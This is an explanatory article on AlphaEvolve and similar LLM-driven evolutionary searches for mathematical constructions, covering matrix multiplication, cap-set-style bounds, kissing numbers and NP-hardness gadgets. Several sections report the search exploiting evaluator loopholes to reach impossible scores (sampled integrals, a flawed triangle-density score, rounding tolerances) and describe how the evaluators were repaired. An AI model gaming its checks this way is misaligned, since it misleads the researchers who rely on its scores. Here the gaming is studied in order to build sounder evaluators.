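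These formulas are not worthwhile for ordinary numbers, because they save one multiplication but raise the number of additions and subtractions from 4 to 18. However, they always keep the entry of A on the left and the entry of B on the right, so they still work when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. Multiplying large matrices takes far more work than adding them, so saving one multiplication is then worth many extra additions.

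A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks. Applying Strassen's formulas to the blocks gives seven block multiplications, and applying them again to each of these gives 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. Applied recursively in the same way, any method of this type that multiplies 4×4 matrices with R multiplications uses R^k = n^(log₄ R) multiplications for matrices of size n = 4^k. The exponent is log₄ 49 = log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807 for R = 49 and log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792 for R = 48, compared with 3 for the school method.

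The saving grows slowly with matrix size. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, five levels of a 48-multiplication method use 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications. Strassen's method uses 49⁵, or about 282 million, so the saving is just under 10%.

### The 4,096 equations

The evaluator must test whether a proposed method multiplies matrices correctly. Three lists of coefficients for each product fully describe a method of this type. For product r, u_r gives the coefficients of the entries of A, v_r gives those of the entries of B, and w_r gives the product's coefficient in each entry of the answer. For Strassen's m1, with entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the lists are u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1).

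The correct answer is a three-dimensional array T, called the matrix multiplication tensor. Its entry for a_ij, b_jk and c_ik is 1, because a_ij·b_jk belongs in c_ik, and every other entry is 0. A method with R multiplications is correct exactly when

T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R,

where u ⊗ v ⊗ w is the array whose entry at position (p, q, s) is u[p]·v[q]·w[s]. Such an array is called a rank-one term, and the smallest number of terms that will do is the rank of T. The number of terms is the number of multiplications.

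For 4×4 matrices, T has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries, 64 of which are 1. The formula is therefore 4,096 separate equations, one for each entry. With 48 terms there are 48 × 48 = 2,304 unknown coefficients, and each equation multiplies three of them at a time. Solving such a system is very hard. Mathematicians still don't know the rank even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known method uses 23 multiplications. Checking a proposed solution takes only a few lines of code:

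```python
import numpy as np

def target(n):
    T = np.zeros((n*n, n*n, n*n))
    for i in range(n):
        for j in range(n):
            for k in range(n):
                T[n*i+j, n*j+k, n*i+k] = 1    # a_ij * b_jk goes into c_ik
    return T

def evaluate(U, V, W, n):                     # one column per multiplication
    U, V, W = [np.round(2*M) / 2 for M in (U, V, W)]
    product = np.einsum('pr,qr,sr->pqs', U, V, W)
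    if not np.array_equal(product, target(n)):
        return None
    return U.shape[1]
```

This is a simplified illustration rather than Google's code, but it includes the same rounding step. Products of three multiples of ½ are multiples of ⅛, which a computer can store without error as long as they aren't enormous, so the comparison with T is exact. (A careful author would also limit the size of the coefficients or do the sums in integers, because very large values would bring rounding errors back.)

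As with the cap sets, the check can confirm a method with 48 multiplications but cannot rule out one with 47.

### How the evolved program searches

AlphaEvolve worked in search mode. Instead of writing down the 2,304 coefficients itself, it evolved a program that looks for them within a time limit. The starting program used gradient descent, a standard numerical method. It fills the lists with random complex numbers and computes a *loss*, the sum of the squared errors between the resulting array and T. It then repeatedly adjusts all the coefficients slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

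Gradient descent can get stuck at a point where every small change makes the loss worse, although much better solutions exist elsewhere. Even when the loss falls almost to zero, the coefficients are usually decimals that satisfy the equations only approximately.

The evolved program in the white paper addresses both problems. To keep the search moving, it adds noise to the coefficients that fades over the run, adds noise to the target array, and occasionally replaces coefficients with random values. Another term in the loss pulls coefficients toward whole and half numbers, gently at first and more strongly later. The rounding step then turns a coefficient that ends at 0.4997 into 0.5. The result is a valid, exact method if and only if the rounded coefficients satisfy all 4,096 equations.

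One term in the evolved code pulls coefficients toward multiples of 1/2, but it penalizes only the smaller of the errors in the real and imaginary parts, which may well be a mistake. This does not affect the correctness of the result, because the evaluator compares the final coefficients with the true T. For the same reason, the evolved program can change its own loss function and even blur the target it is trying to reach.

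To score a program, Novikov and colleagues ran it from many random starting points on several matrix sizes. For each size, they recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and the fraction of starting points that reached it. The fraction is important because the lowest number can only change in whole steps and rarely does. A program that finds a 49-multiplication method in 20% of its attempts is probably closer to finding 48 than one that does so in 2%, and scoring the fraction lets the search favor the first program.

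AlphaEvolve improved on the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. The table lists five of them, along with 5×5×5, where it only matched the best known number. The label 3×4×7 means a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix:

| Size | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2×4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 3×4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5×5 | 93 | 93 |

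The improvements are not all independent. A 4×8 matrix is two 4×4 matrices side by side, so the 4×4×8 record follows from using the 4×4 method twice (2 × 48 = 96), just as the old record was 2 × 49.

### Was it the first?

Novikov and colleagues describe the result as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. Several methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed in other settings.

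Some of them work only if the entries commute, meaning that xy = yx. Shmuel Winograd published one in 1968, based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each entry of a 4×4 product is a sum of four terms, so it needs this identity twice, which makes 32 multiplications for all 16 entries. The corrections x₁x₂ depend only on a row of A and the corrections y₁y₂ only on a column of B, so the method can reuse them, and they add only 8 + 8 multiplications, for a total of 48. But expanding the right-hand side gives y₂x₂ where the left-hand side has x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but not for matrices, so the method can't be applied to blocks and doesn't lower the exponent. It also isn't a decomposition of T, so AlphaEvolve's evaluator could not accept it.

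AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve's specialized predecessor, had earlier found a method that uses 47 multiplications. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, because it relies on the fact that 1 + 1 = 0.

The most serious challenge to the claim comes from a more recent paper, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025). A footnote there credits Igor Kaporin with announcing a similar result in November 2024, about six months before the AlphaEvolve white paper. Kaporin's paper is about finding complex solutions to the same equations by nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique. If his method is as good as AlphaEvolve's, as the footnote implies, AlphaEvolve was the second to reach 48 multiplications.

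The decomposition would still be correct. The evaluator checked whether a method multiplies matrices and counted its multiplications. The claim that nobody had done this before rested on the researchers' knowledge of the literature, which the loop did not test.

### Removing the complex numbers

AlphaEvolve's method uses the imaginary unit i, the square root of −1, in its coefficients. This was partly a human choice, since the starting program already worked with complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so if A and B contain only real numbers, the 48 complex products could require up to 144 real ones, more than twice the school method's 64. The method keeps its advantage in the exponent, which a constant factor does not change, but the matrices would have to be extremely large for that advantage to make up for the extra multiplications.

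Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers in June 2025, within weeks of the white paper. They relied on a symmetry of matrix multiplication itself. For any invertible matrices P, Q and S of the right size,

AB = P · [(P⁻¹AQ)(Q⁻¹BS)] · S⁻¹,

because each matrix meets its inverse and cancels. One can therefore transform A and B, multiply them with a known method and transform the result back. Absorbing the transformations into the coefficients gives a new method with the same number of multiplications. The task was to find P, Q and S that would turn AlphaEvolve's complex coefficients into fractions.

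The structure of the method made this much easier. Its 48 terms fall into two families, of 16 and 32 terms, and a group of 32 symmetries generates each family from a single term. Dumas and colleagues only had to find a transformation that worked for those two terms and for four symmetries that generate the others. The remaining 46 terms then followed. The new coefficients are all fractions, so the method works in any number system that allows division by 2. The same approach removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method for 3×4×7.

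The method's high degree of symmetry is surprising given how AlphaEvolve found it. Novikov and colleagues had suggested that programs that construct an object directly suit problems with highly symmetric solutions, while evolved search programs do better on other problems. Here, a search program with no instruction to look for symmetry found a highly symmetric solution. FunSearch also found symmetric admissible sets, but those had a visible cause in its preference for short programs.

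Kaporin's earlier solution, by contrast, apparently cannot be rewritten without complex numbers. The same three researchers cite a February 2026 proof of this in their 2026 follow-up paper, described below. If the proof is correct, the two 48-multiplication methods are different, even though the evaluator would give them the same score.

A July 2026 revision of the 2025 paper still gives 48 as the lowest number for ordinary arithmetic.

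### Additions, accuracy and speed

The score counts only multiplications, but a method with 48 of them also needs many additions. Written out directly, the version with fractions takes 1,216 additions and scalings. Dumas and colleagues reduced this to 315 by using software to find sums that could be computed once and reused. Two rounds of Strassen's original formulas take only 198 additions. The first round adds 2×2 blocks 18 times, which takes 72 additions of numbers, and the seven smaller products take 18 additions each, or 126 in total.

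For 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, the new method is therefore a step backwards. Even Strassen's is worse than the school method, which needs 64 multiplications and 48 additions. The balance shifts when the entries are large blocks. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, present a version with 284 additions and scalings, 86 more than Strassen's. Suppose the blocks have size b×b and a computer multiplies them by the school method. One block multiplication takes 2b³ − b² operations and one block addition takes b². Saving one multiplication pays for 86 extra additions once 2b − 1 is greater than 86, which means blocks of at least 44×44 and full matrices of at least 176×176. (The 2026 paper also quotes 230 operations for a version of the older method, which would bring the threshold down to 68×68.)

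Accuracy is a separate matter. Computers usually store numbers to a limited number of digits, so every operation can introduce a small error. Fast methods add and subtract intermediate values that later cancel, and the errors do not cancel with them. Researchers describe this with a bound on the largest error in the result, which grows as a power of the matrix size n. The exponent depends on how one measures the size of the input matrices:

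| Method | Exponent, inputs measured by largest entry | Exponent, inputs measured by root of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 1969 | 3.585 | 2.772 |
| 48 multiplications with fractions, 2025 | 4.085 | 2.628 |
| 48 multiplications, more accurate version, 2026 | 3.605 | 2.335 |

A smaller exponent is better. Strassen's method has the best guarantee by the first measure, and the 2026 version has the best by the second. In tests on random matrices with normally distributed entries, the second measure predicted the ranking, and the 2026 version was almost always the most accurate. Dumas and colleagues believe it is the most accurate known method with an exponent below the school method's 3. The ranking might be different for matrices with a few very large values.

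They found this version with the same kind of transformation that had removed the complex numbers, this time choosing P, Q and S to make the error bound small. Every such transformation gives a correct algorithm with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's evaluator checked only correctness and the number of multiplications, so it did not favor more accurate versions.

The number of operations also doesn't determine how fast a method runs. Much of the running time goes into moving data between memory and the processor, and chips have special circuits that multiply blocks of particular shapes very quickly. To speed up matrix multiplication for training its Gemini models, Google had AlphaEvolve score candidates by their measured running time on Google's own chips. The evolved programs changed how large matrices are split into pieces, but not the underlying arithmetic.

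## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

The evaluator for 4×4 matrices could be exact because the problem comes down to 4,096 equations. Many other problems involve infinitely many conditions, such as one for every point on a curve or every prime number, and an evaluator that checks them one at a time can cover only some. In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, reported AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems of both types. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved it on several. On some problems, it also got impossible scores by exploiting the evaluator.

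### Problems, results and cost

The team chose solved and unsolved problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The solved ones tested whether AlphaEvolve could recover known answers. Most of the problems concern a number that mathematicians know only to within a range. A single good example can narrow the range from one side, and AlphaEvolve worked only on that side. Colleagues suggested some of the problems, and a literature search with Gemini 2.5 found another.

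The team set out to report every problem they tried, however briefly, so the study includes many failures. It doesn't show how often AlphaEvolve would succeed in mathematics generally, because most of the problems were ones that the team could turn into a score. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Best result elsewhere | AlphaEvolve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (smaller is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 | Improved |
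| Difference bases (smaller is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Improved |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | Improved |
| Energy of 306 electrons on a sphere (smaller is better) | 43862.569780797 | 43862.569780797 | Matched |
| Longest sequence of discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 380 | Missed |
| Constant in an uncertainty principle (smaller is better) | 0.3102 | 0.3216 | Missed |

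A match is weak evidence if the language model may be reproducing an answer from its training data. On the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result, AlphaEvolve almost immediately proposed the bell curve, which is the known best case. The team therefore hid the topic of some problems. In one, they told AlphaEvolve only that the score was related to number theory. The task was to find an elementary method for estimating how many primes there are, with a perfect score of 1. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the importance of the Möbius function, a standard tool in number theory, but scored 0.938, below the 0.9926 that the mathematician Sylvester had obtained long before.

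Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. On one fairly easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one, but each token cost 15 to 30 times less. On a harder problem, it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model added variety.

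Other groups report similarly low costs. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, at about $15 to $30 per case, to fill a grid with as many 1s as possible without any three rows and three columns having 1s at all nine crossings. A computer can check that condition exactly, and in three cases their grids reached the proven maximum. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's results for two problems using a single open model with 8 billion parameters.

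### Search mode and generalizer mode

In *search mode*, which AlphaEvolve also used for the 4×4 matrices, the language model writes programs that search for mathematical objects. The evaluator gives each program a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and scores the best object the program finds. One call to the model can then lead to millions of tested objects. A model takes much longer to write a program than an evaluator typically takes to score an object, so a search that got only one object from each call would test very few.

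Each program starts from the best object found so far, so programs that can improve on it score higher. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early on, and programs that make small adjustments do better near the end. Anyone can check the final object, but the chain of programs that produced it may be hard to understand.

In *generalizer mode*, the program must build a good object for any size n. The evaluator runs it on many values of n and averages the results. One test was to stack n identical blocks so that the top one sticks out as far as possible over the edge of a table. The best overhang, in block lengths, is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. AlphaEvolve wrote a program with the right form after one or two rounds, although the researchers hid much of the context from it. Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalized better if AlphaEvolve saw earlier solutions only for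 small n.

An evaluator can run a program on only finitely many sizes. One problem asks for a set of about √p numbers, modulo a prime p, with both few different sums and few different products. For p around a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets were slightly better than the best known growth rate would suggest. The team traced the advantage to an effect that becomes negligible as p grows, so the counts were correct but were not evidence of a better growth rate.

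### From a program to a proof: Kakeya sets

The finite-field Kakeya problem shows how the team could close this gap with a proof. The points have d coordinates, each a whole number modulo a prime p, as in the toy grid with p = 3. A line consists of the p points reached by starting at any point and repeatedly adding a fixed step. A *Kakeya set* contains a whole line in every direction, and the question is how small such a set can be. In the 3×3 grid, the smallest has 7 of the 9 points.

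Here AlphaEvolve ran in generalizer mode. Each program had to build Kakeya sets for any prime, and the evaluator averaged their sizes, suitably scaled, over many large primes. In three dimensions, one of the programs gave sets of size

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms and a remainder that grew no faster than p, so the improvement is small.

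The evaluator had tested the program only on particular primes. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula for all primes and wrote a proof. The formula matched the actual sizes for several primes, which made it likely that the proof was right. (Listing the points of the p = 5 set by hand also gives 53.) In one instance, the team also used AlphaProof, another Google system, to translate the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every logical step.

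Neither automatic check worked in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle. The proof also gave the size only up to an error term that grows like p^(3/2), so there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The researchers had to check the proof themselves, and they did the same in five dimensions. The four-dimensional construction was almost the same as one in an earlier paper. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but the model may have seen it in training.

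*Nikodym sets* are closely related. Every point of the space must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyze. Starting from it, the researchers replaced the surfaces with simpler ones and some random choices, and proved that the result improved on both AlphaEvolve's construction and the best one known.

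### When a hint helps

A *difference basis* is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, the differences of {0, 1, 4, 6} are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Mathematicians measure its efficiency by the square of the set's size divided by n, here 16/6, or about 2.667. The previous record used 128 numbers to cover every number from 1 to 6,166, for a ratio of 2.6571.

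AlphaEvolve could not beat this record without help, but it reached 2.6390 after the team gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical algebraic construction. The team supplied the main idea, and AlphaEvolve found a way to use it.

A hint can also be much less specific. For Nikodym sets in the plane over certain fields with q elements, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that leave out on the order of q log q points. When the researchers reran it and told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how, it found several such sets. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of points left out from roughly 94,000 to about a million.

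Hints were not enough for every problem. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the goal is to build a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every step d, the running total of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. The evaluator was exact and gave partial credit, but AlphaEvolve's progress slowed at 200 terms.

When advised to try sequences that are at least roughly multiplicative (for example, the value at 6 is the product of the values at 2 and 3), AlphaEvolve reached 380 terms in the same time, still only a third of the maximum. The advice may have limited the search, because the longest fully multiplicative sequence has 344 terms and the team reports that AlphaEvolve tends to stick to the gist of the prompt's advice. The team ran out of time to try other hints, such as using a SAT solver.

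### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

The kissing number, which counts how many equal spheres can touch a central one, is 12 in three dimensions. Nobody knows the exact value in 11 dimensions, where the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov raised this to 592 in 2022, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593.

The evaluator took a fixed number of unit spheres and placed their centers at distance 2 from the origin. For each pair of centers at a distance d below 2, it added a penalty of 2 − d, so a total of zero meant a valid arrangement. Ordinary computer arithmetic often gives a tiny positive total instead. The team could prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby if the total was below about 10⁻²⁰.

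AlphaEvolve no longer holds this record. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, report 604 spheres as of May 2026, against a proven upper limit of 868. Their platform, EinsteinArena, publishes each problem's evaluator and best solutions so that AI agents run by different people can build on each other's work. Ganzhinov had predicted that the bound could go "well beyond 600", according to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, a news article from a Finnish research institute.

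The agents first looked for an arrangement of 594 spheres and reduced the overlaps until they were far smaller than standard arithmetic can register, so Bianchi and colleagues had to upgrade the evaluator to 80-digit precision. One agent then noticed that certain products of the sphere coordinates were almost whole numbers, and it rounded them to get an exact arrangement. If all the centers x have whole-number coordinates and the same squared length N, two spheres x and y avoid overlapping exactly when the dot product x·y is at most N/2. A computer can test this for every pair without rounding. The platform's creators then had agents extend the arrangement to 604 spheres.

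### How a search exploits a grid

The evaluator for the kissing number checks a finite list of pairs. When a condition must hold over a continuous range, an evaluator that tests only selected points leaves gaps, as with the cosine that passed 101 tests. Such gaps are one cause of the "cheating phenomenon" that Georgiev and colleagues report, and a search can sometimes use them to raise its score without limit.

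*Illustration (not a case from the study).* Suppose the goal is to find a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the smallest possible average. The answer is f = 0, with an average of 0. Suppose also that the evaluator computes the average accurately but tests whether f is negative only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Now consider

f(x) = −A·sin²(10πx).

At each of the 11 test points, 10πx is a whole multiple of π, so the sine is zero and f passes. Halfway between test points f equals −A, and its average over the interval is −A/2. That average is −500 for A = 1,000 and −500,000 for A = 1,000,000, so a large enough A can reach any score.

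Once a function that dips below zero between test points outscores the honest candidates, selection favors deeper dips.

Something similar happened on the first problem the team tried. The goal was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with copies of itself shifted by every distance from 0 to 1. The score was the smallest of these overlaps divided by the square of the function's total area. The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the overlaps by numerical integration, which samples the function at finitely many points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score.

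### Step functions leave nowhere to hide

A different choice of candidates can remove the problem. In the first autocorrelation inequality, f is a function that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its autoconvolution is

(f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx,

and the question is how low the highest point of f∗f can be, relative to the square of the area under f. This also looks like a condition on infinitely many values of t.

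The team only allowed step functions, which are constant on each of n equal pieces. The autoconvolution of a step function consists of straight segments whose corners are at known positions. A straight segment is highest at one of its ends, so the maximum over all t must be at a corner. If the heights of the steps are h₁, …, hₙ, the score is

2n · max_k (Σ hᵢhⱼ over i + j = k) / (h₁ + … + hₙ)².

With two steps of equal height, the sums at the corners are 1, 2 and 1, and the score is 4 × 2/4 = 2. Heights of 2 and 1 give sums of 4, 4 and 1, and the score falls to 4 × 4/9, or about 1.78. AlphaEvolve lowered the record score from 1.50992 to 1.5032, and agents on EinsteinArena have since reached 1.50286.

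For a related inequality, AlphaEvolve found a step function with 50,000 pieces, so jagged that the team could hardly plot it. Irregularity was a sign of cheating in the overlap problem, but it is legitimate here because the evaluator's calculation at the corners also accounts for everything between them.

### Repairing the evaluator

Using more test points is not enough to fix the sine example. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 rejects −A·sin²(10πx) but still accepts −A·sin²(100πx). Choosing new test points at random for each candidate would reject both functions, since they are negative almost everywhere, but it can miss a narrow dip. If the dip covers one ten-thousandth of the interval, 1,000 random points will miss it about 90% of the time, and the search can make such a dip arbitrarily deep.

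A more reliable evaluator bounds the function between the test points. *Interval arithmetic* does this by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. As x goes from 0 to 0.1, 10πx goes from 0 to π, so sin² lies between 0 and 1 and f lies between −A and 0. The evaluator cannot confirm that f stays at or above zero, so it rejects the function.

The computed ranges are sometimes too wide, which would make the evaluator reject good functions. An adaptive evaluator splits any doubtful interval in half and tries again. This only works if the evaluator has a formula for f or a limit on how steep it is. If a candidate program only returns a value for each x, nothing restricts f between the points tested.

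The team used a bound of this kind on a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The *edge density* of a graph is the fraction of pairs of points that are joined, and its *triangle density* is the fraction of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The problem is to find the lowest triangle density for each edge density. Alexander Razborov had already proved which curve these minimum values form.

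AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each of which gives one point on or above this curve of minimum triangle density. The evaluator connected the points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, where smaller was better. But parts of the true curve bulge upward, so a straight line between two points can pass below it. For example, some graphs have edge density 1/2 and no triangles, and others have edge density 2/3 and triangle density 2/9. The line between those two points gives a triangle density of 0.133 at edge density 0.6, while the true minimum is about 0.1415. AlphaEvolve exploited this flaw by placing its points so that the scored area was smaller than the area under the true curve.

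The repair uses the fact that adding an edge to a graph never removes a triangle and raises the triangle density by at most three times as much as it raises the edge density. Each graph therefore gives a valid upper bound on the curve. The bound is flat to the left of the graph's point and rises with slope 3 to the right. In the example, the bound at edge density 0.6 is 2/9, or about 0.222, which is above the true value, but adding more graphs brings it closer. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

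The team noticed the flaw because the score violated Razborov's theorem. On an open problem, a slightly inflated score could have looked like a new record.

One unexpected result came from the researchers' own oversight rather than a fault in the evaluator. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve ruled out fewer cases than they expected, and its examples showed that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions. They revised their conjecture, and another mathematician later proved the revised version.

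Exact arithmetic closes loopholes caused by rounding, but it is slower. For the uncertainty principle in the table above, the team tried both a fast evaluator with ordinary arithmetic, which they call "leaky", and a slower one with exact fractions. Other problems needed a second check after the search. For polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1, the evaluator sampled points on a circle, and the team later tested the best polynomials on a finer mesh.

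Some of AlphaEvolve's results still lack a proof. AlphaEvolve found arrangements of points on a sphere, called spherical designs, that improve on published ones, but the evaluator accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. The researchers left it to future work to prove that exact designs exist nearby.

In a problem about points and lines in the plane, rounding can make it unclear whether a line passes through a point, so the team allowed only points with integer coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This restriction can exclude good answers, because some arrangements cannot take this form.

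### Other lapses

Rounding caused trouble in geometry too. Two infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 touch when their central axes are exactly 2 apart. If the axes are almost parallel, their closest points can be extremely far away, where rounding errors are large. To prevent AlphaEvolve from exploiting these errors, the team required all contacts to fall inside a cube of side 100. It then found seven cylinders that all touch each other to within a tiny numerical error, which matches a known result.

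Sometimes the search settled on solutions that were valid but useless. When the team looked for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about graphs, the search could easily get stuck on constant functions, which make the two sides equal. The researchers added a penalty for nearly constant functions, which changed the scoring but not the conjecture, and still found no counterexample.

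Georgiev and colleagues also list unreliable calls to cheap language models among the weaknesses that the search exploited. AlphaEvolve allows a language model to grade candidates, which carries the same risk because selection will favor candidates that the model mistakenly grades highly.

Small tolerances can also change the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenEvolve's evaluator for packing circles into a square lets circles overlap by up to a millionth of a unit. They repaired their own solution by shrinking the circles slightly. Taking a millionth off each of the 26 radii lowers the total by 0.000026, which is less than the solution's lead of about 0.00012 over AlphaEvolve's published total.

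An evaluator based on an exact formula can also contain programming errors. Wang and colleagues report that several typos in the code Google released for the third autocorrelation inequality made the evaluator score a different problem. They corrected the code, so their results for that inequality are not directly comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

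## Ramsey graphs, hardness proofs and quantum algorithms

A gap in a fast evaluator does less damage if a slower, stricter program checks the winning candidate after the search. In the cases below, researchers planned for a second check or made sure that outsiders could run one. The second check matters much more in the case where AlphaEvolve also wrote the fast evaluator.

### How a gadget proves that a problem is hard

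The MAX-k-CUT problem is to divide the points of a graph into k groups so that as many edges as possible run between different groups. It is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so people settle for algorithms that guarantee some fraction of the best answer. For four groups, the best known efficient algorithm guarantees about 0.857 of the optimum. Hardness results show that guaranteeing more than some larger fraction is NP-hard.

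Many of these proofs translate a problem that is already known to be hard into the new one, one constraint at a time. The small piece of the new problem that replaces each constraint is called a *gadget*. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, illustrate the idea with a classic gadget for constraints of the form "x1 or x2 or x3". It adds a helper variable z and replaces the constraint with ten shorter ones:

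```
x1                  x2                  x3                  z
not x1 or not x2    not x2 or not x3    not x3 or not x1
x1 or not z         x2 or not z         x3 or not z
```

If at least one of x1, x2 and x3 is true, the right choice of z satisfies seven of the ten. If all three are false, no choice satisfies more than six. Anyone can confirm this by trying all 16 combinations. (The paper's printed list has "not x" in the last row, which seems to be a slip, because the all-false case then reaches seven.)

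Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish a list of three-variable constraints that can all hold at once from a list in which no more than about 7/8 can. If all the original constraints can hold, the best assignment satisfies 70% of the short constraints after the translation. If no more than about 7/8 can, it satisfies at most about 7/8 × 70% + 1/8 × 60% = 68.75%. An efficient algorithm that always came within 1% of the best answer would satisfy at least 69.3% in the first case, so it could distinguish the two. Guaranteeing more than 68.75/70, or about 0.982, of the best answer is therefore NP-hard. A gadget with a wider gap between its two counts, relative to its size, gives a stronger result.

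The gadget is finite, but the theorem covers problems of every size because copies of the gadget replace every constraint. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) call this "lifting" in *AI as a research partner*. Edel's theorem played the same role for FunSearch's admissible sets. In both cases, people prove the general argument once, and a computer searches for a better finite object to put into it.

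### Three hardness results

A smaller number is a stronger hardness result for cuts, but a larger number is stronger for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of points.

| Problem | Best hardness result before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-4-CUT | 0.9883 | 0.987 |
| MAX-3-CUT | 0.9412 (0.9853 with gadgets from standard starting points) | 0.9649 |
| Metric travelling salesman | 117/116 | 111/110 |

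The MAX-3-CUT gadgets replace equations such as x + y + z = 1 modulo 3. If nearly all the equations can hold, 57/62 of the edges can run between groups. If only about a third can hold, at most about 55/62 of the edges can. The ratio of these fractions is 55/57, or 0.9649. This is the best result with this method, but an earlier proof that used a more specialized starting point is stronger.

The MAX-4-CUT gadget has 19 variables, and some of its connections have 1,429 times the weight of others. The theorem gives its two fractions as 0.9349 and 0.9238, whose ratio is 0.9881 rather than the printed 0.987, so one of these figures is probably wrong. A ratio of 0.9881 would still narrowly beat the old record.

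In the metric version of the travelling salesman problem, a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. AlphaEvolve's gadget adds 10 units to a tour's length when its equation holds and at least 11 when it doesn't. The previous gadget added 13 and 14, so the one-unit gap is now larger relative to the total.

This problem needed the most human work. In the earlier proof, the gadget was not separate from the rest of the argument, so an evaluator could not score it on its own. Nagda and colleagues rewrote the proof so that the result depended on two quantities they could compute from the gadget alone. They believe the improvement came largely from the new gadget's asymmetry, whereas people tend to narrow such searches by assuming symmetry.

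### An evolved evaluator

To score a MAX-k-CUT gadget, the evaluator must find the largest number of edges that can run between groups. With 19 variables and four groups, there are 4^19 (about 275 billion) ways to assign the variables to groups, and trying them all was much too slow. Even with three groups, AlphaEvolve slowed significantly at 11 variables.

The researchers therefore gave AlphaEvolve a simple brute-force evaluator and had it evolve a faster one. They generated test graphs from 20 random models and scored each candidate by the largest number of variables it could handle in an average of one second. For three groups, the best evaluator did most of its computation with a highly optimized numerical library. For four groups, it used *branch and bound*, which abandons a partly completed division when no completion could beat the best division found so far. In both cases, the new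 evaluator was about 10,000 times faster on the final gadget size.

Checking less is an easy way to make such a program faster, but it tends to inflate scores. A good gadget allows few edges between groups when its equation fails, so the evaluator has to find the division with the most such edges. If it skips that division, its count is too low and the gadget looks better than it is. A search that uses this evaluator would then favor gadgets for which the evaluator misses the division with the most edges between groups.

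Nagda and colleagues used two safeguards against fast but incorrect evaluators. Each candidate evaluator had to give the right answers on the test graphs, and a separate language model judged whether its code was correct. Each safeguard let some incorrect evaluators through when used alone. The researchers inspected the code and concluded that the two together were enough.

The test answers were a weak point. Brute force could not produce answers for the largest graphs, so the researchers used answers from earlier evolved evaluators that had already passed the same tests. An error missed at one graph size could have become the "correct" answer at the next.

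The theorems don't depend on the evolved evaluator, because the researchers checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force method. The evolved evaluator scored a 19-variable gadget in about a second, which suggests that brute force would need almost three hours. At that rate, checking a single winner is easy, but checking 10,000 candidates would take more than three years on one machine.

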